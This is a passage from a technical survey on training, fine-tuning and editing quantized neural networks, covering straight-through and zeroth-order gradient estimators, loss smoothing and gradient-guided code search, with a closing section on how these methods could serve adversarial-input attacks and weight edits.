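### Training through the rounding

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much of an adapter survives rounding in a model with 120 billion parameters. They kept the update small to improve how the model uses tools without changing how it reasons. Even the 16-bit format BF16 was too coarse to preserve most of the update. The median change was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed by at least half a step.

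To measure how much of the change survived rounding, they treated the change as a vector of all weights and divided its length after rounding by its intended length. The ratio was 34% in BF16. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed version of the model, the ratio was 8% to 12% in the layers with 8-bit weights and zero in those with 4-bit weights, where no codes changed.

The 34% overstates how much of the intended update survives. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a full step, often much farther than intended, and the rest don't move. The cosine similarity between the surviving and intended changes was therefore only 0.26, so the model moved about 9% of the planned distance (0.34 × 0.26) in the intended direction.

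Their remedy is to train the adapter with a straight-through gradient. Every forward pass uses the rounded sum of the original weights and the adapter, so *B* and *A* play the role of latent weights. This didn't increase the share of the update that survived, but the loss now measured the effect of that share. Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step computer tasks, were:

| BF16 model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Surviving share | Cosine similarity |
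|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.3% | – | – |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Adapter trained through the rounding | 69.1% | 34% | 0.26 |

Since both adapters moved the stored weights by the same amount, the size of the surviving change can't explain the gap. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second adapter's training also simulated the deployed model's 8-bit attention arithmetic, and each kind of adapter was trained only once.

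If no update reaches half a quantization step, the rounded weights don't change, and training keeps computing gradients for the original weights. When Sandha and colleagues used the same learning rate for every layer, no code in the 4-bit layers had changed after 105 training steps. They estimated that those layers would need a learning rate about 100 times higher, and froze them instead.

Another option is to train only quantities the format can store. Li, Wang and colleagues froze all codes and trained only the scales, rounding them during training to values the format allows. The merged model is therefore identical to the trained one, and it reached 93.7% on Banking77. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) instead trains an adapter whose entries can take only three values. The adapter moves the quantized weights along their grid, so merging it loses nothing.

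### Leaving the edited layer unrounded

*MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids requantization by keeping the edited layer in floating point. The system edits a model's facts on a phone, whose neural processor is fast at integer arithmetic but supports only forward passes. The edited layer accounts for 0.89% of the computation in Qwen2.5-3B, so leaving it unrounded adds little overhead. The rest of the model uses 8-bit and 16-bit integers.

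MobiEdit uses ROME's formula, but without backpropagation it needs another way to find the value *y*. It adds a small random vector *u* to *y*, subtracts the same vector, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(y + \mu u) - L(y - \mu u)}{2\mu}\, u$$

Here μ sets the size of the perturbation. Averaging this over several random vectors gives an estimate of the gradient, which the system uses to update *y* as usual.

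Lu and colleagues argue that this estimate suffers less from rounding than backpropagation does. They treat rounding errors as random noise. In backpropagation, every layer passes on the noise and multiplies it, so its variance can grow rapidly with depth. In the forward-only estimate, noise enters only through the two losses. If each has an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the estimated slope is

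$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}{(2\mu)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

The number of layers doesn't appear in this formula, but it still matters because σ² includes the errors that build up over the whole forward pass. According to the paper's own analysis, those errors grow with depth. The step size μ matters too. If the losses have a standard error of 0.01, the slope's standard error is 0.07 for μ = 0.1 but 0.71 for μ = 0.01.

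The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. MobiEdit uses fixed scales, so the same input always produces the same rounding errors. Many of these errors will cancel between two nearby passes, but an activation that crosses a rounding boundary causes a jump, so the true error can be smaller or larger than the formula gives. A fair test would compare the estimate with a straight-through gradient in the same quantized model, but the main experiments compare MobiEdit with full-precision editors.

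In those experiments, MobiEdit scored 80.1 out of 100 for edit success, about 14 points below the best methods. It needed 6.2 GB of memory, compared with 46 GB for ROME. Lu and colleagues attribute the 46 GB to a training program without memory optimization, so part of the saving comes from the inefficient software used to run ROME. They put the activations that ROME stores for backpropagation at over 10 GB and the model's full-precision weights at another 12 GB. One edit with MobiEdit took 20 to 33 minutes, depending on the phone and dataset. Its gradient estimates are so noisy that, without early stopping and reuse of earlier computations, editing takes about 20 times as many steps as with backpropagation.

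### Choosing whole steps directly

An editor can also skip continuous changes and choose new codes directly. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) had language models do this for a small image classifier whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 81.4% to 60.4% when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The language models were given both the full-precision and the rounded weights as text. They had no tools or data and couldn't run the network, so they had no gradient or measured loss to guide them.

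Claude Opus 5.5 changed 11 of the 20,280 codes and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 13 and raised it by 4.0 points. Both applied the same rule to the network's kernels, the 3 × 3 grids of weights that it slides over the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a kernel's output depends mainly on the sum of its nine weights. If a kernel's rounding errors add up to more than about half a step, the rule rounds one of its weights the other way.

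To see why this helps, let *e*ᵢ be the rounding errors in units of the scale *s*, and *E* their sum. Split each of the nine inputs into their average *m* and a deviation *d*ᵢ. The error in the output is then

$$s\,m\,E + s \sum_i e_i d_i$$

In a smooth part of the image, the deviations are small, so the first term dominates. In one of Urban's examples, the rounding errors add up to 1.35 steps. One weight is 1.55 steps, which would normally round to 2. Rounding it to 1 instead makes that weight slightly less accurate but reduces the sum to 0.35, which removes about three quarters of the output error on a smooth patch.

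The first edits covered only the first layer, because the arithmetic for the others didn't fit in a single answer. When Urban allowed several answers, Opus changed 1,364 codes across four layers and reached 77.95%. A program that applied the rule exactly reached 77.80%. AdaRound, which also used sample images, reached 80.7%.

The larger gain is good evidence for the rule. The gains from 11 and 13 changes are less certain because each comes from one run, and a single change in the early layers can shift accuracy by about a point. Urban also didn't test random changes for comparison. Success depended on the prompt too. Sonnet, for example, made no changes when it received the network layer by layer.

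These edits can't disappear, because each is already a whole step. They also show that a few well-chosen steps can improve the output even if each makes its own weight less accurate. But for the language models, the original weights were available as a target and showed which weights had been nearly halfway between two codes. Someone who has only the codes lacks that information, and someone who wants to insert a new fact needs a different target, such as ROME's value *y*.

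With such a target, the same idea improves the matrix example. Nearest rounding left the first output unchanged because it treats each weight separately, and all three changes were too small to survive rounding. Raising only the third code in that row by one step increases the output by 0.1, close to the intended 0.12, and does not change the output for the input (1, −2, 0). An editor can find such a step by hand in a matrix this small, but a real layer has millions of codes and needs a search.

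## Estimating gradients from forward passes and smoothed losses

Comparing the losses of slightly different versions of a network gives an estimate of the gradient without differentiating the rounding. MobiEdit finds its target value this way, and similar methods can train all the weights of a quantized network. These methods estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss, so they can correct some of the errors of the straight-through estimator. Their main difficulty is that the gradient estimates are noisy.

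### The two-sided estimator

The standard method applies MobiEdit's two-sided comparison to the weights and rounds them in both runs. With *n* random vectors *u*ᵢ, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and with ε again setting the size of the noise, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(Q(w+\varepsilon u_i)) - L(Q(w-\varepsilon u_i))}{2\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

Yang and Aamodt call this n-SPSA, after the simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation that James Spall published in 1992. It is a zeroth-order estimator because it uses loss values and no derivatives.

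If the noise is Gaussian, the mean of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, use the identity behind this. Write *F*(*w*) for the rounded loss L(Q(*w*)). Averaging *F* over Gaussian noise means integrating *F* against a bell curve centred at *w*. Moving *w* moves the bell curve, which is smooth, so the derivative falls on the curve and never on *F*:

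$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(w+\varepsilon u)\right] = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(w+\varepsilon u)\,u\right]$$

The two-sided version has the same mean because *u* and −*u* are equally likely. The stepped loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the estimator is deliberately biased as an estimate of that gradient.

With other noise, the estimator also has a finite-difference error. For the earlier loss round(*x*)² at *x* = 0.3, with uniform noise of up to half a step, the smoothed loss has a slope of 1, but the two-sided estimate averages 1.26. These errors cancel across the interval from 0 to 1.

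The estimator avoids the straight-through gradient's sign errors in Yang and Aamodt's example. The loss there never falls as θ grows, so every comparison gives an estimate that is positive or zero, whereas the straight-through gradient at θ = 0.24 is −0.25.

However, many of these estimates are zero. The value 0.24 is 0.26 below the rounding boundary at 0.5, so any perturbation smaller than 0.26 leaves the code at 0 in both runs. This happens in 52% of draws with uniform noise of up to 0.5, and in every draw if the noise never exceeds 0.1. If the weight comes from a stored code, any perturbation below half a step is rounded away, just as a small edit is.

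Small perturbations also make the estimate noisier. For a weight at a random position in its cell, halving the perturbation halves the chance that the code changes, but dividing by the smaller ε doubles the estimate when it does. The mean stays the same and the variance roughly doubles.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Suppose the smoothed loss is nearly a straight line over the length of the perturbation, with gradient *g*. The estimate from one random vector is then about *u*(*u*ᵀ*g*), the gradient's component along *u*, pointed along *u*. Its mean is *g*, because the entries of *u* are independent with variance 1. For *d* weights and Gaussian noise, its average squared length is (*d* + 2)‖*g*‖². Subtracting the squared length of the mean and averaging over *n* vectors leaves a total variance of

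$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2$$

For a network with 7,960 parameters, the error of a single estimate is typically about 89 times as long as the gradient, and for a billion parameters it is over 30,000 times as long. Rounding adds further variance because it makes the loss change in jumps.

For the error to be as short as the gradient, *n* must be about as large as *d*, and each random vector requires two forward passes. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass, whatever the number of weights, so the straight-through gradient is a natural way to choose the direction in which to measure.

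### FOGZO: measuring along the straight-through direction

Yang and Aamodt's method, FOGZO (first-order-guided zeroth-order gradient descent), does this during quantization-aware training. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the straight-through gradient as usual and divide it by its length, which gives a unit vector *ĝ*ₛ.
2. Mix it with random noise *u* to get a direction *v*, where *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and β sets the mix:

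$$v = \sqrt{\beta}\,s\,\hat g_s + \sqrt{1-\beta}\;u$$

3. Measure the rounded loss at *w* + ε*v* and at *w* − ε*v*.
4. Divide the difference by 2ε, multiply by *v*, and pass the result *G* to the optimizer.

The expected value follows from the same approximation as before, *G* ≈ *v*(*v*ᵀ∇L_smooth). When we multiply out *vv*ᵀ, the cross terms average to zero because *u* has mean zero, and *uu*ᵀ averages to the identity matrix. This leaves

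$$\mathbb{E}[G] \approx \beta\,\hat g_s\left(\hat g_s^\top \nabla L_{\mathrm{smooth}}\right) + (1-\beta)\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{smooth}}$$

The first term is the straight-through direction scaled by the measured slope of the loss along that direction. This term vanishes if the straight-through gradient is perpendicular to the true gradient, and its sign flips if the straight-through gradient points the wrong way. The second term is the unbiased gradient, which is noisy.

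Yang and Aamodt set ε to match the noise implied by the surrogate, which for plain rounding is 0.289 steps. In the example with θ = 0.24 and no added noise (β = 1), FOGZO compares the losses at 0.529 and −0.049, which round to 1 and 0. The losses are 0.75 and 0, so *G* is 0.75/0.577 = 1.3, and training correctly lowers θ. But at θ = 0.1 both points round to 0, so *G* is zero, and only added noise can move a point across the rounding boundary.

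Even when the mixing ratio β is close to 1, *v* can be mostly noise, because *ĝ*ₛ has length 1 while *u* has a length of about √*d*. With 7,960 parameters and β = 0.999, the noise part of *v* is 2.8 times as long as the straight-through part. For their largest language models, Yang and Aamodt lowered β only to 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ by the end of training, which makes the noise less than a fifth as long as the straight-through part. In these runs, FOGZO mostly rescales the straight-through gradient by a measured slope. The remaining noise may still matter, since in their tests on smaller networks β = 1 did not consistently beat the plain estimator.

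They first compared all three methods on the 7,960-parameter network, trained on MNIST with 2-bit weights. n-SPSA could beat the straight-through estimator with enough samples, and FOGZO matched n-SPSA's loss with 796 times less computation. However, the training loss was still 1.97 with FOGZO, compared with 2.02 with the straight-through estimator and 0.23 for the unquantized network. Guessing among ten digits gives 2.30, so neither quantized network learned much.

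The results on larger networks are more informative. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and perplexity for a small language model, all with 2-bit weights. The scale was either fixed and shared by all layers or learned separately for each layer.

| Network | Fixed scale, STE | Fixed scale, FOGZO | Learned scales, STE | Learned scales, FOGZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
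| DeiT-Tiny (accuracy) | 62.72% | 70.06% | 72.76% | 72.92% |
| ResNet-18 (accuracy) | 79.92% | 80.42% | 80.23% | 80.04% |
| LLaMA-9M (perplexity, lower is better) | 109.95 | 105.64 | 104.31 | 99.74 |

For DeiT-Tiny, learning the scales helped more than FOGZO did, and with learned scales, FOGZO's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. Its gains for language models were more reliable but modest. With 2-bit weights and activations, FOGZO lowered perplexity from 22.90 to 22.72 in the largest model tested (300 million parameters, including embeddings).

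FOGZO's two extra forward passes increase the computation per update by about two thirds, since a backward pass takes roughly as much as two forward passes. Yang and Aamodt therefore also compared the methods at equal training time. In a model with 30 million parameters outside its embeddings, 3.7 hours of straight-through training on extra data gave a perplexity of 38.25. Switching to FOGZO for the last 30% of training gave 37.93 in the same time. FOGZO also needs 32-bit latent weights, because 16-bit weights lose its small perturbations.

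### Stochastic rounding of perturbations and updates

A finished model has no latent weights to perturb, so a method that works directly on its integer codes needs integer perturbations. *QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) produces them by stochastic rounding, which rounds each value up or down at random so that the average result equals the original value. For example, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

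If the same rounded vector serves both to measure the loss and to update the weights, the estimate depends on its square. For a perturbation of 0.3, the square should be 0.09, but the rounded value is 0 or 1, so its square averages 0.3. QuZO instead rounds each perturbation twice, independently, giving *u*₁ and *u*₂:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\bar w+\varepsilon u_1) - L(\bar w-\varepsilon u_1)}{2\varepsilon}\,u_2$$

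where *w̄* stands for the quantized weights. The product of the two roundings averages 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, as it should. QuZO then applies stochastic rounding a third time, to the update itself.

Zhou and colleagues show that this removes a bias, but the bias may be minor. If all perturbations use the same scale, reusing one rounding multiplies the expected gradient by the same factor for every weight. For noise with a standard deviation of one step, this factor is about 7/6, which is equivalent to a slightly higher learning rate. The proof also lets ε shrink to zero, which isn't possible on an integer grid, so finite-step error remains. Two roundings still helped in a 4-bit test on the language model OPT-1.3B, where training failed to converge with one rounding but was stable with two.

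On Llama-2-7B with 8-bit integer weights and activations, QuZO beat training with low-precision straight-through gradients on all eight tasks, including the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, where it scored 77.71 against 70.13. Two stronger baselines, which also use backpropagation but quantize more carefully, beat QuZO on three tasks. QuZO used up to 2.94 times less memory than low-precision backpropagation. Zhou and colleagues simulated the low-precision training and haven't yet implemented it with low-precision kernels, the routines that would run it on real hardware.

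### Carrying the rounding error forward

Stochastic rounding gives the intended update on average, but individual weights deviate from it randomly. If the intended change is 0.2 steps per update, nearest rounding never changes the code. Stochastic rounding moves it one step with probability 0.2, so after 25 updates it has moved five steps on average, with a standard deviation of two.

Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, avoid both problems by saving the rounding error *e* and adding it to the next update:

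$$a_t = \alpha \hat g_t + \gamma\, e_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta k_t = \mathrm{round}(a_t), \qquad e_t = a_t - \Delta k_t$$

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how quickly old errors fade. With γ = 1 and an intended change of 0.2 per update, the sum grows to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which rounds to 1. The code moves by 1, and an error of −0.4 carries over. After that, the code moves every fifth update, so it changes by the intended 0.2 per update on average.

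The code plus the saved error is equivalent to a latent weight. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu prove that this sum follows the path of full-precision training driven by the same gradient estimates, and that the code stays within half a step of that path. But the proof assumes γ = 1, whereas most of their experiments use 0.9. With γ = 0.9, a constant update accumulates to at most ten times its size, so one smaller than 0.05 steps never changes the code.

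The method stores only the random seeds and rewards of the last 50 updates and recomputes the errors from them each time, because storing the errors in 16 bits would take more memory than the 4-bit model itself. This works only if older errors have faded, so the decay factor γ must be below 1.

The test task was Countdown, in which a language model combines given numbers to reach a target. An 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B solved 4.50% of problems before training, 15.85% after training with QuZO and 37.40% with the new method. The gap was also large at 4 bits. Storing the errors in full, which should work at least as well as recomputing them, gave only 33.30%, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

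In a second experiment, faster fading hurt performance. With γ = 0.58, updates below 0.21 steps can't accumulate enough to change a code, and a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 4.55%, up from 3.50% at the start. With γ = 0.9 and the same history of ten updates, it reached 13.05%.

### Changing only the scales

*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces QZO, which keeps the integer codes fixed and perturbs only the scales. With weight-only quantization, the loss changes smoothly with the scales, so the estimator approximates an ordinary gradient and no perturbation is lost to rounding. Perturbing only the scales also makes the variance factor *d* about 130 times smaller for OPT-6.7B, which has 6.65 billion weights but only about 50 million scales, roughly one for every 128 weights.

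Training still collapsed until Shang and colleagues limited the measured slope to between −100 and 100. They present a proof that this clipping leaves the estimate unbiased, but that can't be right, because clipping only ever shortens an estimate. For Gaussian noise *z* and a loss that is straight over the perturbation, the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{clip}(z^\top g)\,z\right] = g \cdot P\left(|z^\top g| < 100\right)$$

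If clipping affects 10% of the draws, the average estimate is 10% too short. Its direction is still correct for a single batch of data, but across batches, clipping shrinks large gradients the most, so it can change the overall direction. This bias may well be worth accepting to keep training stable.

Shang and colleagues compared QZO, which they used to train 4-bit models, with MeZO, which applies the two-sided estimator to all the weights of a 16-bit model. On Llama-2-7B, QZO scored 85.5 on SQuAD and used 5.0 GB of memory, while MeZO scored 80.7 and used 14.8 GB. But on CB, a small test of textual inference, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.6 with QZO and 91.1 with MeZO.

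### Training integer weights from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so noisy gradients can be good enough. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needs many more random perturbations per update. Their method, EGGROLL, perturbs each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, usually of rank one, so thousands of perturbed networks can share most of their computation. This made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with ordinary random matrices. The combined update can still have full rank because it averages many different perturbations.

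Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers. A weight changes only when its combined update passes a threshold. With up to 1,048,576 perturbations per update, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, which shows that a language model can learn without latent weights or a surrogate derivative. A full-precision transformer trained with backpropagation reached 3.58, but the architectures differ, so this doesn't show that EGGROLL is the better training method.

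Their theory is less informative about quantized networks. They prove that as the number of weights grows and the noise shrinks fast enough, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. The proof requires the loss to be smooth within a region of fixed size around the current weights. If a network rounds its weights, some weight is almost always very close to a rounding boundary, so no such region exists. The theorem also covers only the average update, so it doesn't establish how many perturbations are needed to overcome the noise.

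### LOTION: smoothing the loss before differentiating

In *LOTION*, Kwun, Morwani and colleagues (2025) smooth the loss by rounding the weights stochastically, which they call randomized rounding, and then look for a formula for the smoothed loss. For a single weight, this has the same effect as the uniform noise behind the plain straight-through estimator, so the smoothed loss is again linear between neighbouring quantized values.

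For a quadratic loss with curvature *h*ᵢ for weight *i*, the formula is exact:

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(w) = L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\, s_i^2\, \tau_i (1-\tau_i)$$

Here τᵢ is the weight's position between its two neighbouring grid values, from 0 to 1. The added penalty is zero at the grid values and largest halfway between them.

This penalty removes the oscillation described earlier for the loss (*q* − 0.4)², where *q* must be 0 or 1. The curvature is 2 and the step is 1, so the smoothed loss is (*w* − 0.4)² + *w*(1 − *w*) = 0.16 + 0.2*w*. Its slope is 0.2 everywhere between 0 and 1, so training pushes the weight towards 0, which gives the lower loss.

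Random rounding alone doesn't have this effect. If the forward pass rounds randomly and the backward pass uses the straight-through gradient, the average gradient in the example is −0.8(1 − *w*) + 1.2*w* = 2(*w* − 0.4), which is the gradient of the unrounded loss, without the penalty. Kwun and colleagues tested this variant on a language model with 150 million parameters and 4-bit weights. The validation loss was 3.608, worse than the 3.315 from ordinary quantization-aware training.

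They prove that the exact smoothed loss is continuous if the original loss is, and that its lowest value equals the lowest loss of any quantized network. The two minimums are equal because every smoothed value is an average of losses at allowed weights, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and the smoothed and original losses are equal at allowed weights.

Neither property means that training finds the best quantized network. With fixed scales, the codes are at a local minimum of the smoothed loss if no one-step change to a single code lowers the loss, even if changing two codes together would lower it. The guarantees cover only weights, and Kwun and colleagues leave activations to future work.

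The language-model experiments depart further from the theory. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation, and Kwun and colleagues estimate the curvatures from squared gradients. They also multiply the penalty by a factor chosen from 3,000 to 100,000, although it is 1 in the theory. Part of this factor may compensate for averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them, which underestimates the curvature. The guarantees don't apply to this modified loss.

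The results are good nonetheless. Validation losses after training from scratch and rounding to the nearest value were:

| Model and weight bits | Full-precision training, then rounding | Quantization-aware training | LOTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, 4 bits | 3.864 | 3.315 | 3.276 |
| 300 million parameters, 4 bits | 3.606 | 3.223 | 3.103 |
| 300 million parameters, 8 bits | 2.999 | 2.997 | 2.991 |

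At 4 bits, the larger model's improvement of 0.12 over quantization-aware training corresponds to about 11% lower perplexity. These models use one scale per weight matrix, and the advantage might be smaller with the finer-grained scales common in practice.

### What an attack or an edit would need

All six methods come from papers about training. FOGZO and LOTION were developed for training from scratch, and QuZO, QZO and quantized evolution strategies for fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL for both. None of the papers reports tests on adversarial inputs or on edits to individual facts. However, MobiEdit uses the basic two-sided estimator to edit facts, and the SPSA attack, which testers use to check for gradient masking, uses it to find adversarial inputs.

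To attack an image, the attacker adds noise to the pixels instead of the weights and moves in the direction that increases the loss. The gradient estimate is much less noisy here, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers. With 1,000 random vectors, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the smoothed gradient. That takes 2,000 forward passes per step, or 40,000 for an attack of 20 steps.

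A version of FOGZO could reduce this cost when the activations are quantized. The attacker would compute a straight-through gradient for the pixels, mix in noise, and measure the loss in both directions. Three details would have to change:

- The rule for choosing ε no longer works, because the rounding happens inside the network and "half a step" has no fixed size in pixels. The perturbation has to be large enough to change some activation codes, but smaller than the attack's limit.
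- The sign version of PGD discards the size of the measured slope. Without added noise, the measurement could then only confirm the straight-through direction, reverse it or, if the slope is zero, stop the attack.
- The loss should use logits. A saturated softmax gives the same loss at both points, so forward passes alone don't cure this form of gradient masking.

LOTION's penalty is harder to apply to activations than to weights. Randomly rounding activations in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the errors are no longer independent. If the network accepts floating-point inputs, an attacker doesn't have the problem that QZO and the methods for integer weights solve.

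Edits to stored codes are closer to what these methods already do. QZO could be used unchanged, although changing one scale changes a whole group of weights. FOGZO would need larger perturbations or new latent weights, since its noise never exceeds half a step.

Under LOTION's formula, the smoothed loss has a kink at a stored weight with gradient *g*. Its slope is *g* − ½*hs* below the weight and *g* + ½*hs* above it, where *h* is the curvature and *s* is the step. Lowering the code therefore reduces the estimated loss only if *g* exceeds ½*hs*. This is the same threshold derived earlier for a safe whole step. With a reasonable curvature estimate, an editor could use it to discard many harmful changes before measuring them.

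## Letting the gradient propose and the measured loss decide

The gradient gives a quick estimate of how changing a quantized model's codes will affect the loss, but the estimate can't be trusted over a whole step. Running the model with the changed codes gives the true change in loss, but there are far too many possible changes to test them all. Guided search uses the gradient to choose which changes to try, and keeps a change only if the loss of the actual quantized model falls. The bit-flip attack by Rakin and colleagues works the same way, except that its goal is to raise the loss.

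Measuring the loss limits the harm from finite-step error. In the earlier example with loss 2(*w* − 0.7)², the gradient wrongly predicts that a step from 1 to 0 will lower the loss. The search runs one forward pass, finds that the loss rose, and restores the old code, so the mistake wastes only that pass. Measuring the loss also limits the harm from the bias of a straight-through gradient in a network with quantized activations. The gradient may suggest poor changes, but the measured loss includes the real rounding, so the decision to accept a change doesn't share the bias.

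### What measuring the loss can't fix

A search that tries only the changes the gradient proposes can miss changes that would lower the loss. In Yang and Aamodt's example, the gradient at code 0 proposes moving up to code 1, but the loss is higher at 1 than at 0 and lower at −1. Measuring the loss prevents the step to 1, but the search stays at 0 unless it sometimes tries a step in the opposite direction.

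It can also miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose two weights can each be 0 or 1, and the loss is

$$3(w_1 - w_2)^2 + 2 - w_1 - w_2$$

With both weights at 0, the loss is 2. Raising either one alone increases the loss to 4, but raising both reduces it to 0. The gradient is −1 for each weight, so it correctly points toward raising both, but a search that tests one code change at a time rejects each change.

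Repeated passes over the codes solve part of this problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReQuant*, refine the codes of a finished language model by reducing the squared error in each layer's output relative to the full-precision model. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so moving one weight by Δ changes it by

$$\Delta E = -g\Delta + h\Delta^2$$

where *g* is the rate at which the error falls as the weight rises, and *h* is the sum of the squared inputs that the weight multiplies. The formula has no finite-step error, so the method can check a change without running the model. It tries up to two steps in each direction for every code, accepts only changes that lower the error, and by default goes through all the codes four times.

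Every accepted change alters *g* for the other weights in its row, so a code change that didn't lower the error in one pass may lower it in the next. For example, let the error be (*w*₁ − *w*₂)² + 2(*w*₂ − 1)², with both weights at 0. Raising *w*₁ to 1 first would increase the error from 2 to 3. But if the search first raises *w*₂ to 1, the error falls to 1, and raising *w*₁ to 1 then lowers it to 0.

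If the passes continue until no code changes, changing any one code by up to two steps can't reduce the error, but changing several together still might. Ma and colleagues report that several passes brought the results of simple nearest rounding close to or past those of GPTAQ, a much more elaborate rounding method. Their search requires the full-precision weights as a target, and reducing the error in one layer doesn't guarantee a lower loss for the whole model.

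Testing many changes together can find useful combinations, but the measured loss reflects only their combined effect. If 60 changes each lower the loss by 0.01 and 40 each raise it by 0.01, the search accepts all 100, including the harmful ones. If only 40 lower it and 60 raise it, the search rejects all 100.

Small batches of data also make the measured changes in loss noisy. Suppose each measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a search tries ten changes that have no real effect and their errors are independent, the best of them will seem to lower the loss by about 0.077 on average, and at least one will seem to help in 99.9% of cases. Measuring the selected change again on new data removes this selection effect but requires more forward passes.

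### GradCodeS step by step

GradCodeS, the search method of Wu and colleagues, fine-tunes a quantized model by repeating these steps with a new batch each time:

1. Update the scales by gradient descent, keeping them within the values that the format allows.
2. Compute the code gradient, which converts the weight gradient into units of code steps.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the current codes. The result is the reference point, which usually isn't a whole number.
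4. Sample *M* candidates, each a complete set of valid codes, with codes near the reference point more likely.
5. Measure the loss of every candidate on the same batch and keep the best one. If none beats the current codes, keep those.

The running example of a weight with code 3 and a code gradient of 0.2 shows how the sampling works. With a step size of 2, the reference point is 3 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.6. One of the sampling rules that Wu and colleagues suggest gives each code *u* a probability proportional to

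$$\frac{1}{|u - k_{\text{ref}}| + \varepsilon}$$

where *k*_ref is the reference point and ε is a small positive number. If the search allows only codes within 1 of the reference point, it picks code 2 about 40% of the time and code 3 about 60% of the time.

Code 4 is 1.4 away, so the search can't pick it. With this radius, the search never tries a step against the gradient, so it would stay stuck at 0 in Yang and Aamodt's example. A larger radius would allow such steps.

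The sampling rule also determines how many codes change at once. With ε = 0.001, a code with zero gradient stays unchanged 99.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues also suggest probabilities proportional to exp(−*x*²), where *x* is the distance to the reference point. Under that rule, the same code would change 42% of the time, so a candidate for a large matrix would arbitrarily change a huge number of codes.

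A low-rank version reduces the number of choices by writing the code changes as the product of two thin integer matrices. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights and a rank of 8, the search covers 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. After training, the changes become part of the codes, so the stored model doesn't grow.

Only the code changes have to pass the loss test. GradCodeS applies the scale update without checking whether it helped.

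### What the guarantee requires

If the scales stay fixed and the search measures the loss on all the data, the loss can never rise, because the current codes are always among the options. This part of the guarantee needs no assumption about the gradient. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected progress:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{new}}] \;\le\; L - \alpha\,\eta\left[1 - (1-q)^M\right]\|\nabla_k L\|^2$$

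Here *L* is the current loss, η is the step size for the codes, ∇ₖ*L* is the code gradient, and *q* is the probability that a single candidate is good. A good candidate contains only single steps downhill, and its distance from the reference point is at most *c* times the current codes' distance from that point, where *c* is below 1. The expression in square brackets is the probability of getting at least one good candidate. If *q* is 5%, 20 independent candidates give a 64% chance.

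The bound promises progress only if

$$\alpha = 1 - c - \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\kappa^2\,\eta\,(1+c)^2 > 0$$

where *h* is now the largest curvature of the loss and κ limits how far the weights move per unit of change in the codes. This requires a small η. But if η is so small that the reference point moves no code by more than half a step, every candidate other than the current codes is at least as far from the reference point as the current codes are. None can then count as good, so *q* is zero.

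For a single weight with scale *s* and weight gradient *g*, both requirements can hold only if |*g*| > ½*hs*, which is also the threshold for a safe whole step. For single-weight changes, the theorem therefore guarantees progress only where the earlier bound already did. The practical advantage is that the search can also accept changes below the threshold if they turn out to lower the loss.

### PV-Tuning: fewer codes, larger steps

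*PV-Tuning* (Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, also uses separate continuous and discrete updates, alternating between two steps. The P step keeps every code fixed and adjusts the values that the codes stand for, for example by changing the scales. The V step keeps those values fixed and chooses new codes.

If both steps find the best possible answer, the loss never rises, although it may not reach its lowest possible value. But the exact V step is impossible for a real model, because even 100 weights with four allowed values each have about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

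A simple approximation is to take a gradient step and round each weight to the nearest allowed value. Rounding then undoes most of the changes, because they are smaller than half the gap between allowed values. Malinovskii and colleagues found that the lowest learning rate that changed any code also made training diverge.

They solve this by changing only a small share of the codes at a time and taking much larger steps. This works because the loss curves less when fewer weights move together. For the loss (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)², the curvature is 2*n* if all *n* weights move together but only 20 if ten of them do. In the language model TinyLlama-1.1B, the estimated curvature was 9,481 when all 969 million weights in its linear layers could change and 33 when only 13 million could.

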